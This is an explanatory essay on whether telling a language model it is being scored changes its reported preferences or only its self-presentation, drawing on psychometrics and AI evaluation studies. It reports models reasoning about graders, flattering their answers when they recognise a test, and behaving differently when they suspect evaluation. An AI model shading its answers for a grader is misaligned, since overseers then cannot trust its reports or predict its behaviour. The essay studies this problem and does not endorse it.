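# When a language model is told it is being scored, do its preferences change or only its self-presentation?

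## What are a reported preference, a scoring notice and a self-presentation register?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about what they prefer. A model asked whether it would rather write a poem or debug code will usually pick one and give a reason. Some researchers collect many such answers to learn whether a model has interests that deserve consideration, and others do so to find out what values it learned in training. The answers can change when the prompt says that someone will score them. The model's preference may have changed, so that it would now act differently too, or the model may only be presenting itself differently, as a job applicant describes the same hobbies one way to friends and another way to an interviewer.

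A *reported preference* is what a model says it prefers, whether in a rating, a choice between options or free text. A *scoring notice* is a statement in the prompt that someone will score, grade or evaluate the model's answers. The *grader* is the person, program or model that assigns the score. *Preference* on its own means a disposition that guides the model's choices on more than one occasion, whether or not the model experiences anything.

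### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure doesn't require the model to consult a stored list of likes. Any words in the prompt can change the probabilities, including those of a scoring notice.

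In an invented example, an experimenter asks a model 100 times whether it would rather write a poem or debug code, and the model picks the poem 80 times. The experimenter then adds the sentence "your answers will be scored" and asks another 100 times, and the model picks the poem 45 times. The notice has clearly affected the answers, but we can't tell from these results whether it changed the model's preferences or only its self-presentation.

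Training offers some reasons to expect an effect of this kind. A model first learns to predict a large body of human writing, including exam scripts and cover letters, where people write differently because someone will judge them. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, this stage aims at the character set out in *Claude's Constitution*, which states that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

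Graders may reward qualities other than the ones they say they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities that people called important in AI responses with the ratings they gave. The match was close to zero when the researchers measured those qualities by features of the text, and positive when they used other participants' impressions. Those impressions varied with length, formatting and refusal language. A model trained on such ratings could learn to write long, neatly formatted answers even though nobody had asked for length.

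A model can have a habit like that without any idea of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper treats this as a property of a model in a given setting, so the same model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

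Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, at the start of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader the prompt had not mentioned in most of its long agentic coding episodes (tasks that it works through in many steps, using tools). In training environments concerned with alignment, helpfulness and honesty, the rate was around 5% by the end. Questions about poems and code look more like the material in these environments, so it would be rash to assume the coding figure applies to them. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on reward-seeking as a threat model, argues that a model can know that a training signal exists without having any drive to pursue it. A model might therefore learn from a scoring notice that it is being scored and not care about the score.

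### Ways of asking for a preference

Researchers elicit preferences with rating scales, choices between options and open questions. Anthropic used all three in its assessment of Mythos 5.1's possible welfare. For the ratings, another model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, around 25 times for each of 41 starting questions. When a question touched on something potentially negative, the interviewer asked for a rating from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The average was 4.41, a little above neutral. For the poem-or-code example, a rating question would be "How much would you like to write a poem, from 1 to 7?" Ratings are easy to average, but a model can lower its rating from 6 to 5 merely because 5 sounds more measured.

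For the choices, Anthropic offered the model pairs of realistic tasks and turned the results into a ranking of 3,640 tasks, using the Elo system that chess players know. A close relative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each task a number *b* and sets

P(poem chosen over code) = e^b(poem) / (e^b(poem) + e^b(code)).

The difference between the two numbers is then the natural logarithm of the odds. In the invented case, the poem leads by ln(80/20), or about 1.39, without the notice and trails by about 0.20 with it. These figures summarize which word the model produced and would be the same whatever caused the switch, so they don't measure how much the model likes each task.

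A question about preferences can also either force a choice or allow neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two abstract values they put first, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Those two answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. A forced choice would have recorded all of those replies as preferences for one value or the other. The same could happen with poems and code. If a model prefers neither, a scoring notice may determine which one it picks, and the results will then seem to show a change in preference even though the model had none.

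Free text lets a model explain itself or decline, but somebody (usually a second model) has to decide which option the answer favours. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes an experiment that measured the preferences of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 over the same twelve tasks, both in free text and in a structured format that forced a choice. In both formats, each model rated the same tasks above doing nothing and the same tasks below it. The sizes of the ratings differed, for some tasks by more than the margins of error, partly because both models often refused in free text to choose between two tasks they disfavoured. These differences arose without any mention of scoring, so a fair test of a scoring notice has to keep the format fixed.

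All of this yields reports, whereas a *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from choices or effort. The literature uses the term loosely. Mahajan and colleagues apply it to the action a model selects in a written dilemma, and the twelve-task experiment applied it to picks between tasks that the model never had to carry out. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) came closer to the ordinary sense. It placed the model in a virtual environment of four rooms containing letters to read and answer. One room held letters on topics the model had reported liking, and the others held coding problems, repetitive chores or disparaging remarks. The model could move freely between rooms, though in some sessions the favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter and the disparaging remarks only 2. Its moves were still text, but unlike answers to a questionnaire,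 they determined what it had to deal with next.

### What the notice could change

The mildest change is in *register*, the tone, wording and style of reasoning that a speaker adapts to a situation. The linguist Allan Bell argued that speakers vary their style mainly according to who is listening. The sociologist Erving Goffman described how people manage the impression they make when they have an audience and relax when they do not. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) applied both ideas to language models in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* and found that the variety of a model's vocabulary depended on what the prompt said about observers. They attribute no intentions to the model and claim only that its output varies with its input. The term *self-presentation register* likewise implies no intention. It means the register a model adopts when the context suggests that it matters how its answers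 come across.

In the poem-or-code case, suppose the model answers without the notice, "The poem. Playing with words beats hunting for a missing bracket." With the notice, it answers, "I would select the poem, as it allows for originality, although debugging offers clearer criteria for success." The second answer is stiffer and more analytical, and the mention of criteria suggests that scoring is now part of the reasoning. The model picks the poem both times, so a forced-choice questionnaire would record no effect, but someone reading the full text might think the answers came from different characters.

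Now suppose that with the notice the model answers, "Debugging, because it produces something useful." The experimenter leaves the notice in place, explains that the scoring covers only the answer already given, and lets the model choose actual tasks. It chooses poems as often as before and works on them just as thoroughly. The model has changed the option it names for the sake of appearance, but the disposition behind its other choices is the same. Survey researchers call this pattern in people *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, and Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports it in GPT-4's answers to personality questionnaires. Reward-seeking could produce the same answer if the model believed that this grader likes practical replies. The model would have to assume this, because the notice doesn't include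 scoring criteria.

In another version, the model says "debugging" and acts accordingly. It fixes bugs when given a free choice of tasks, gives up a reward to keep fixing them, and drops a half-finished poem when a bug report arrives. This preference may be sincere. A person who writes poems for pleasure may honestly prefer the algebra question in an exam, because an exam is a bad place for work that has no right answer. The change might disappear when the scoring notice is removed, but a preference can depend on circumstances and still guide choices while they last.

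The *preference reading* of a changed answer is that the notice changed what the model prefers, so its other choices in that context should change too. The *presentation reading* is that the notice changed how the model presents itself, which can alter the option it names while its preference stays the same. The bug-fixing model fits the preference reading, and the model that praised debugging and went back to poems fits the presentation reading. (Some doubt that there is a settled preference underneath for either reading to be about.)

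A model's preferences and its self-presentation can both change at once. Suppose that when the model is told it is being scored, its answers go from favoring poems 80 times in a hundred to 45, as before, while its actual picks go from 80 to 65. Part of the shift in its answers also appears in its picks, and the rest looks like self-presentation. Subtracting one shift from the other gives only a rough estimate, since answering a question and picking up a task are different acts and the rates may not share a scale. If the model assumes that the grader will also see its picks, choosing to debug may also be self-presentation.

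### Why the difference matters

In a welfare assessment, what it would take to respect a model's preference depends on whether the scoring notice changed the preference or only the model's self-presentation. Tagliabue and Dung leave open whether models can have welfare, but assume that if they can, it correlates with preference satisfaction. On that assumption, when a model under a scoring notice says it prefers debugging, its developer ought to offer it more debugging if the preference has changed. If only the self-presentation has changed, more debugging would give the model less of what it prefers.

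Anthropic says that its welfare results may reflect any combination of character, tone, evaluation awareness and welfare, and that it cannot yet cleanly separate them. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. During training, a version of Mythos 5.1 told its interviewers that it hedged criticism of Anthropic more because it was aware that "the audience is also the trainer". It was speaking to that same audience, so the remark is open to the same doubt. In *Claude Opus 5*, the outside commentator thezvi allowed that another Claude model's unusually good welfare and alignment results might be genuine, but read them mainly as a sign that it was "the best test taker".

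More is at stake in an audit of a model's values than in a question about poems. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes preferences about a model's own fate, such as shutdown, from preferences about outside entities, which can affect how it treats its users. An auditor might ask whether a model would rather admit a serious mistake or conceal it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model following its developers' intentions behaves identically to one following the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Both models will say they would admit the mistake, so the auditor can't tell from a good score which kind of model answered.

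They behave differently when no grader is present, because the reward-seeking model no longer has a grader's approval to guide it. Predicting how a model will behave in unscored use therefore requires evidence from conditions the model believes are unscored, and deleting the notice may not create those conditions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the invented case, the model may already have suspected a test when it answered the hundred questions without the notice.

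## What changes in a model's answers when it is told it is being scored?

No published study seems to have given a model the same survey of its preferences with and without a sentence saying that its answers will be scored, although anyone with access to a model could run the poem-or-code experiment in an afternoon. Existing experiments approach the question indirectly. When researchers gave models personality and health questionnaires in forms the models could or could not recognize, the models chose very different options. Other experiments mentioned evaluation or observation to models that were solving maths problems or debating, and the wording of the answers changed much more than the substance.

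### Changes in the option chosen

The best-known result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models answered each item with a number from 1 to 5. The researchers varied the number of items in each prompt and opened a new conversation for each batch so that the model could not see the earlier ones. Twenty statements about things like enjoying parties look more like a personality test than one does.

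GPT-4 scored 3.25 on conscientiousness and 2.87 on neuroticism when given one item per prompt, and 4.20 and 2.02 when given twenty. Its scores on all five traits moved towards the end of the scale that people tend to admire, by an average of 0.82 points. Salecha and colleagues converted this to 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. A shift that large would move a person from the middle of the population to ahead of about 88% of it.

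The study's other headline figure, 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, comes from comparing prompts that contained one item with prompts that contained ten. GPT-4 moved by 1.06 on the same comparison, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by only 0.18. The researchers ran each model 30 times. Paraphrasing the items or shuffling their order made little difference. A habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain the shift, because reversing the items' wording reduced it by only about half.

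Salecha and colleagues tested whether models could recognize a personality survey by showing them five random items and asking where the questions came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5, whose answers had also shifted less than those of GPT-4 and Llama 3. When the researchers told the models they were completing a Big Five personality survey, the answers moved in the desirable direction even when the prompt held a single item. For GPT-4, the effect was about as large as that of asking five items together.

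This last test comes closest to a scoring notice, and it is the most informative part of the study because the number of items stayed the same. But the added statement named the type of survey without mentioning a grader or a score. The name alone could change the answers if, for example, the model had learned from completed personality tests in which most people describe themselves favorably. Because the models replied only with digits, the study found changes in the options they chose but could not detect changes in wording.

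O'Malley (2026) applied the same idea to health in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. O'Malley told four OpenAI models to imagine being a random member of the public and fill in questionnaires on anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), alcohol use (AUDIT) and lifestyle (FANTASTIC). In the naive condition, the model received each question in a separate call. In the informed condition, it received the whole questionnaire at once, so it could recognize which one it was. Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times under each condition. The table gives the average total scores alongside published averages for people.

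| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini, naive → informed | GPT-4o, naive → informed | o1-mini, naive → informed | o1, naive → informed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (higher is worse) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (higher is worse) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (higher is worse) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
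| Lifestyle (higher is better) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 pairings of model and questionnaire, the informed answers were significantly more desirable. Some of the shifts would matter a good deal in a clinic. For example, the o1 model's alcohol score fell from 11.7 to 7.2, which puts its imagined respondent below the usual threshold of 8 for hazardous drinking. The two exceptions were both on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's score hardly changed and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when it was given the whole questionnaire.

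It is less clear that a wish to look good, or something that works like one, produced these numbers. O'Malley points out that a full questionnaire is also a longer prompt, which might lead the model to answer in a formal clinical register whether or not it infers that it is being judged. Mixing many kinds of question might also push the answers towards the middle of the scale. O'Malley still considers social desirability the most likely explanation, partly because Salecha and colleagues found their effect with a single item. But that control used personality questions, and nobody has repeated it with these health questionnaires.

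Another possibility is that a model that recognizes a questionnaire has a better idea of how ordinary people answer it, and the prompt had asked for an ordinary person. Most of the informed scores in the table are closer to the human averages than the naive scores are, and even GPT-4o mini's odd result on alcohol moved toward the human average before overshooting it. This evidence is only suggestive. O'Malley included the human averages for orientation and warned against a formal comparison, because the models' imagined person had no stated age or sex. Under either explanation the models chose different answers, but they were answering as an invented member of the public, so their answers are poor evidence about what a model reports preferring for itself.

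Models can produce a flattering profile when asked for one. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models the same personality inventory under instructions to answer honestly and to "fake good", and the models' ratings differed greatly between the two. Here, too, the chosen option changed, though a scoring notice doesn't tell the model to fake good.

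An audience can have a large effect on a model's answers even when nobody tells the model to be agreeable. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh and Izadkhah (2026) had models debate without giving them an explicit objective. Each agent made public statements and also gave private answers that the other participant never saw. The study tested ten models in three scenarios, with five variations of each. An agent's public and private decisions differed about 3% of the time in the baseline setting and roughly 40% of the time when the social setting pressured it to align with others. Its survey answers diverged under that pressure as well. The audience therefore affected which option an agent chose as well as how it worded its answer. But that audience was a fellow participant with a social relationship to the agent, and a model may treat an anonymous grader quite differently.

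### Changes in wording

In studies using tasks with checkable answers, mentioning evaluation in the prompt has mainly changed how models present their answers. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) ran six comparisons on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. In most of them, one prompt resembled an exam, with rubric-style headings and a request to show the working, and the other resembled an ordinary work request. The researchers ran each comparison at medium and high reasoning settings.

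In the arithmetic comparison, with 50 runs for each combination, the exam-like prompt lengthened the reasoning by 363 characters at the medium setting and 296 at the high one. Accuracy rose by 2 and 12 percentage points, respectively. The proportion of replies that contained only the answer, the format an automated system would need, fell by 42 and 40 points. Across problems, extra length was only weakly correlated with extra accuracy (0.07 at the medium setting and 0.27 at the high one).

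The code-repair comparison separated appearance from substance more clearly. Each reply had to be a single marked block containing the corrected code. At the high setting, the exam-like prompt raised the share of replies in the right format by 26 percentage points, while the share containing the required code patterns did not change. With only 19 items in each cell, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but such a change could impress a grader who looks mainly at the layout.

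The length results are hard to interpret because the exam-like prompts asked for length, so a model that showed its working was following an instruction. The comparison that most resembles a scoring notice has the same problem. One prompt warned that someone would review the reasoning and asked for steps, while the other asked for the final answer as briefly as possible. The first prompt produced well over a thousand more characters of reasoning, but the comparison can't show how much of that extra text came from the prospect of a review. Accuracy with the first prompt was 4 points lower at the medium setting and 8 points higher at the high setting. With 24 runs per cell, those differences amount to one fewer correct answer and two more, respectively.

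Ahmed and colleagues also varied what the prompt rewarded, which avoids some of the difficulty. The model solved the same sort of maths problems after a prompt that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. It hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of replies when the prompt praised caution, compared with 4.2% when it praised confidence. It also gave half as many confident wrong answers when caution was praised (four rather than eight). Accuracy was identical at the medium setting. At the high setting, the model got three more answers out of 24 right when caution was praised, so its choice of answers may have changed a little. The clearer change was in how sure the model sounded, which followed what the prompt praised.

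The debate experiment by Covas and Hidalgo Toledo kept the task the same and changed only the description of who was watching. In each session, four agents running on GPT-5.2 spent ten rounds discussing whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The researchers ran 20 sessions under each of five framings:

- university researchers were observing and evaluating the agents;
- someone was observing and evaluating them, with no institution named;
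- an automated AI auditor was doing so, with no humans present;
- university researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring or evaluating;
- nobody was observing, and the agents were completely isolated.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured vocabulary by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Between the first and last rounds, the ratio rose by 24.9% when researchers were evaluating, 22.2% for the AI auditor, 20.6% when nobody was observing and 17.7% for the passive audience. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference between 24.9% and 17.7% was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a difference between evaluated and unobserved agents, the comparison most relevant to a scoring notice. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the gap between the researchers and the AI auditor as partial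 evidence that human evaluators have a stronger effect than automated ones, but it seems to me too small to support that conclusion.

Hmm.

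## Why can survey answers alone not tell the two explanations apart?

When GPT-4 rated itself as more conscientious on a longer questionnaire, Salecha and colleagues could see the rating but not what had produced it. Any survey that compares answers with and without a scoring notice has the same limitation, which statisticians call an identification problem. A quantity is *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different data, so that enough data would reveal it. The share of a changed answer that comes from preference is not identifiable from survey answers alone, because a change in preference and a change in self-presentation can produce the same answers.

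### One change, many ways to divide it

Suppose a model has to choose between summarizing a report (option A) and inventing a riddle (option B). It picks A in 62% of trials without a scoring notice and in 81% with one. The notice therefore raises the log-odds of A by 0.96, from ln(62/38) = 0.49 to ln(81/19) = 1.45.

Log-odds are convenient here because separate influences on a choice can simply add up:

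log-odds of choosing A = *p* + *s*

Here *p* is how strongly the model's preference favours A, and *s* is how strongly its self-presentation favours naming A. Either number can be negative. If the notice changes them by Δ*p* and Δ*s*, all the survey tells us is that

Δ*p* + Δ*s* = 1.45 − 0.49 = 0.96.

The table gives three splits that satisfy the equation. The last column shows how often the model would pick A under the notice if its self-presentation had not changed.

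| Change in preference | Change in presentation | Choice of A with presentation unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0 | 81% |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 62% |

All three splits fit the observed 62% and 81% exactly. They differ only in the last column, which the survey doesn't measure. The two changes could also go in opposite directions. For example, the preference for summaries might have grown by 1.50 while the model played it down by 0.54 because it expected the grader to enjoy riddles.

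The 62% isn't a clean measure of the preference either, because a model without a scoring notice is still answering someone. Its log-odds of 0.49 also combine preference and self-presentation in unknown proportions.

Since 1.45 is about three times 0.49, the notice might also have made the model follow the same preference more consistently, without making the preference or the self-presentation favour A any more than before. This couldn't explain the poem-or-code example, where the majority choice switched. But *p* + *s* leaves the possibility out, and even if we accept that simplification, we don't know the split between *p* and *s*.

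### The same problem in psychological testing

Psychologists face this problem whenever they compare two groups on one questionnaire. Their name for the condition that would make the comparison safe is *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), which argues for AI-specific tests in place of human ones, gives the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

A survey has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. For a scoring notice, the trait is the model's preference, and the two "groups" are the same model with and without the notice. Invariance then means that a given preference leads to the same distribution of answers in both conditions. If the notice changes only the model's self-presentation, invariance fails, because the same preference leads to a different distribution of answers.

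Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why answers alone can't settle whether it has. In the model they use, the log-odds that a member of group *g* says yes to question *j* are

*a*ⱼθ + *d*ⱼ + δⱼ

where θ is the person's trait, *a*ⱼ is how strongly the question responds to that trait, *d*ⱼ is how easy the question is to say yes to, and δⱼ is an extra push that the question gives this group only. Now add some number *c* to the trait of everyone in the group and subtract *a*ⱼ*c* from every δⱼ. The two adjustments cancel, so the predicted answers are exactly the same, although the second description gives the group a different trait level.

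Their numerical example has five questions with equal *a*ⱼ and group-specific pushes of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the group's average trait by 0.8 and lowering each push by 0.8, to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. In a scoring experiment, the first set of numbers could describe a model whose preference didn't change but which overstated it on two questions. The second would describe a model whose preference grew by 0.8 but which understated it on four.

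In both descriptions, the answer to the fifth question moves 0.8 further than the answer to the first. If all five questions measure one preference and respond to it equally strongly, this difference rules out a change in that preference alone, which would have moved every answer equally. But if the notice pushed every answer equally far in the flattering direction, the result would be indistinguishable from a change of preference. And when each question concerns a different preference, as in a ranking of thousands of tasks, we would expect uneven movement under either explanation.

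Self-ratings can mislead when taken at face value. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after an intervention designed to reduce dogmatism. Interviews suggested that the participants had found it beneficial, and Howard and colleagues proposed that the participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic had changed. The interviews raised this possibility, since the ratings would have looked the same if the intervention had backfired. A scoring notice could similarly lead a model to read "which do you prefer?" as "which is the better choice?"

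### Why more answers do not help

With 100 trials in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the rise of 0.96 runs from about 0.32 to 1.60. With 10,000 trials in each, it narrows to between 0.90 and 1.02. The extra trials measure the total rise more precisely, but they don't show how much of it comes from changed preferences and how much from changed self-presentation. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point for questionnaires with at least three questions. The trade-off between trait and question effects is the only ambiguity in its model, and it remains even when both groups grow without limit.

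Prior knowledge doesn't solve this problem. A researcher might reasonably start out thinking that a single sentence is unlikely to change a preference much. After the survey, that researcher will have a better estimate of the total change in the answers, but will divide any given total between preference and self-presentation exactly as before. The conclusion about the split would come from the starting opinion, however many trials the survey includes.

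Averaging answers over many paraphrases of a question reduces the effect of wording quirks, such as a model picking A only when the question says "summarize" and not when it says "sum up". It doesn't remove the scoring notice's effect on self-presentation, because the same notice accompanies every version. Paraphrasing the question also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the rest can affect the answers more. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small open-weight models on personality questionnaires. In most of the models, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols for the options moved the answers further than paraphrasing the question did.

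Checking for consistency is not a reliable remedy, because answers can also be consistent through *response bias*, a tendency towards one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the question asks. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a set of personality and risk questionnaires and tasks, and separated response bias from traits. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on the personality questionnaire, compared with 9–16% between people. On instruments where all or nearly all the questions pointed the same way, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally read as a sign of a coherent trait. On instruments with a balance of opposite questions, consistency fell to around zero, because the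 models had been consistent about which end of the scale they chose.

Balanced questions can expose a model's habit of agreeing with everything, because such a model will agree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", but they don't expose self-presentation. A model that only presents itself as calm will reject the first statement and accept the second, just as a calm one would. Meyer and colleagues note that social desirability would show up as a trait in their analysis. Other questionnaire designs may be better at detecting self-presentation, but a high consistency score can't show that they are.

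### Why the model's own explanation does not help

An experimenter could ask the model directly whether it answered differently because it was scored. If the notice is still in place, the reply goes to the same grader. Either answer might be accurate, but a "yes" could also serve to make the model look candid, and a "no" to make it look consistent. The experimenter would have one more answer without knowing how much self-presentation had affected it.

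Even without an audience to please, a model may not report what influenced it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models that answered this follow-up attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Larger models may do better, and an expert's opinion isn't a scoring notice, but the result shows that a model's failure to mention an influence is poor evidence that the influence was absent. Eftekharizadeh adds that the omission could occur because the model doesn't draw on the cue at all when it composes the explanation, or because it draws on the cue without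 saying so.

The experimenter could instead remove the notice, open a new conversation, show the model both sets of answers and ask what happened. The model would then be reading a record, much as an outsider would. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models could predict how often they would behave in certain ways, for example by abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were consistent across repeats but had almost no correlation with their measured behaviour (0.04). With records of their own past behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.19, but a separate model that read the same records reached 0.28. Models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. The study tested predictions of behaviour, not accounts of a preference, but its results give little reason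 to expect a model to have special insight into why its answer changed.

Blandfort and Pawar found that when a model was asked about itself rather than about AI agents in general, its estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower. Asking a model directly about its self-presentation may therefore prompt more of it.

### Why tone does not settle it

A model that expects a score might deliberate more, and deliberation can change a considered preference. More deliberation could also produce the talk of criteria and trade-offs that can seem like a performance and gives the presentation reading much of its appeal. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode off (or, for one model, at its minimum) and then on. The majority verdict changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model,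 and the ethical framework the model named as its basis changed in 9% to 19%.

Some of those changes may be noise, since verdicts varied between repeats of the same setting on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The model also chose from six frameworks but only two verdicts, so the framework had more room to change. The evidence that extra reasoning changes a model's answers is therefore modest, but it is enough that we can't safely infer that a model doesn't mean an answer because it sounds analytical.

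Experiments on people give stronger grounds for caution. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 participants about four political issues, such as capital punishment. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant, and only some of these knew that person's views. The results below are for participants who wrote down their thoughts before stating their attitudes.

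| Expected listener | Complexity of thoughts (1–7) | Attitude (1–7, higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 4.80 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 |

People thought in more complex ways when they didn't know their listener's views, but their attitudes barely changed, whereas a liberal listener changed their attitudes with little added complexity. Anyone who treated an analytical style as a sign of changed opinions would therefore have picked the group whose opinions had barely changed.

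The shift towards the liberal listener may have been partly sincere. Participants who stated their attitudes before they had time to write anything down showed no significant shift. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the others had tried to understand the listener's perspective and had adopted some of it. But part of the shift remained after the researchers adjusted for the thoughts that participants had listed, and flattery could explain that part. Tetlock and Mellers later wrote in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter for the US National Academies, that accountability can influence either what people say they think or how they actually think.

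An unchanged tone doesn't show that a model is sincere either. The models in Salecha and colleagues' study replied with single digits, which have no tone, and their answers still became more flattering. A model could also keep a relaxed tone because it expects the grader to like it.

An analytical tone would help tell the two explanations apart if it were more common under one than the other. If it accompanied 70% of real changes in preference and 70% of changes in presentation alone, observing it would leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged. To find the true percentages, a researcher would need a set of changed answers whose causes were already known, which a survey can't supply.

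### Which assumptions would make the split identifiable

Psychological testing usually solves this problem with an *anchor*, a question known to be free of group-specific effects. In the report-or-riddle example, an anchor would be a second question that depends on the same preference but on which the notice does not affect self-presentation. Suppose the notice raises the log-odds on that question by 0.30. If the preference affects both answers equally strongly, then 0.30 of the original 0.96 is a change in preference and the remaining 0.66 is self-presentation.

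The calculation is wrong if either condition fails. If self-presentation contributes 0.20 to the change in the anchor, the preference has changed by only 0.10. If the anchor responds to the preference half as strongly as the original question does, the true change is 0.60. The calculation gives a precise-looking estimate in every case, and the survey answers don't show when it is wrong. A suitable anchor is also hard to imagine, because telling a model that its answers will count could affect how it presents itself in all of them.

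Without a known anchor, a researcher can assume that most questions are free of presentation effects. In Wallin and Huang's five-question example, this means treating the median push as zero, which recovers the original description because three of the five pushes are zero. Chen and colleagues show that a version of this method works when more than half of the questions are unaffected and all questions respond equally strongly to the trait. It is often plausible that most questions are unaffected in a school exam with a few unfair questions, but much less plausible with a scoring notice, which applies to every answer in the survey. A researcher could instead assume that presentation effects cancel out across questions, but self-presentation would probably push most answers in the flattering direction. Wallin and Huang point out that the responses alone can't justify either assumption.

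A researcher could also assume that one sentence can't change a preference, which attributes the whole 0.96 to presentation, or that the model doesn't manage impressions at all, which attributes it to preference. Either assumption determines the split, but only by deciding the answer in advance. Evidence from outside the survey might be more useful, such as choices the model makes when it believes nobody will score them, provided the notice can still affect its preference there.

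## Can a better questionnaire separate them?

Psychologists have long tried to design questionnaires that people can't easily fake, and several of their methods also change language models' answers. It is less clear that the new answers are better evidence of what a model prefers.

### Reverse-worded questions

A reverse-worded question asks about the same thing from the opposite side, as "I find summarizing reports tedious" does for "I enjoy summarizing reports". Meyer and colleagues use such questions to split a model's ratings into two parts. On a scale from 1 to 5, let *F* be the average rating of the ordinary statements and *R* the average rating of the reversed ones. Then

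trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

response bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

Suppose a model rates the two statements about reports 4 and 2, which gives a trait of 4 and a bias of zero. If a scoring notice changes the ratings to 5 and 3, the trait stays at 4 and the bias rises to 1. The model now agrees more with everything, so the higher first rating doesn't show new enthusiasm for reports. If the ratings change to 5 and 1 instead, the trait rises to 5 and the bias stays at zero. The formula counts this whole change as a change in the trait, whether the model now prefers summaries or only claims to.

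The check is still worth making, because the bias is often large. Among the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, those that agreed more with the ordinary statements also agreed more with their opposites, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81 on the five personality traits. In people, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82. Five models gave the same number to every statement. Forced choices need a similar precaution, such as swapping the order and labels of the options on half the trials.

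### Pairs that look equally good

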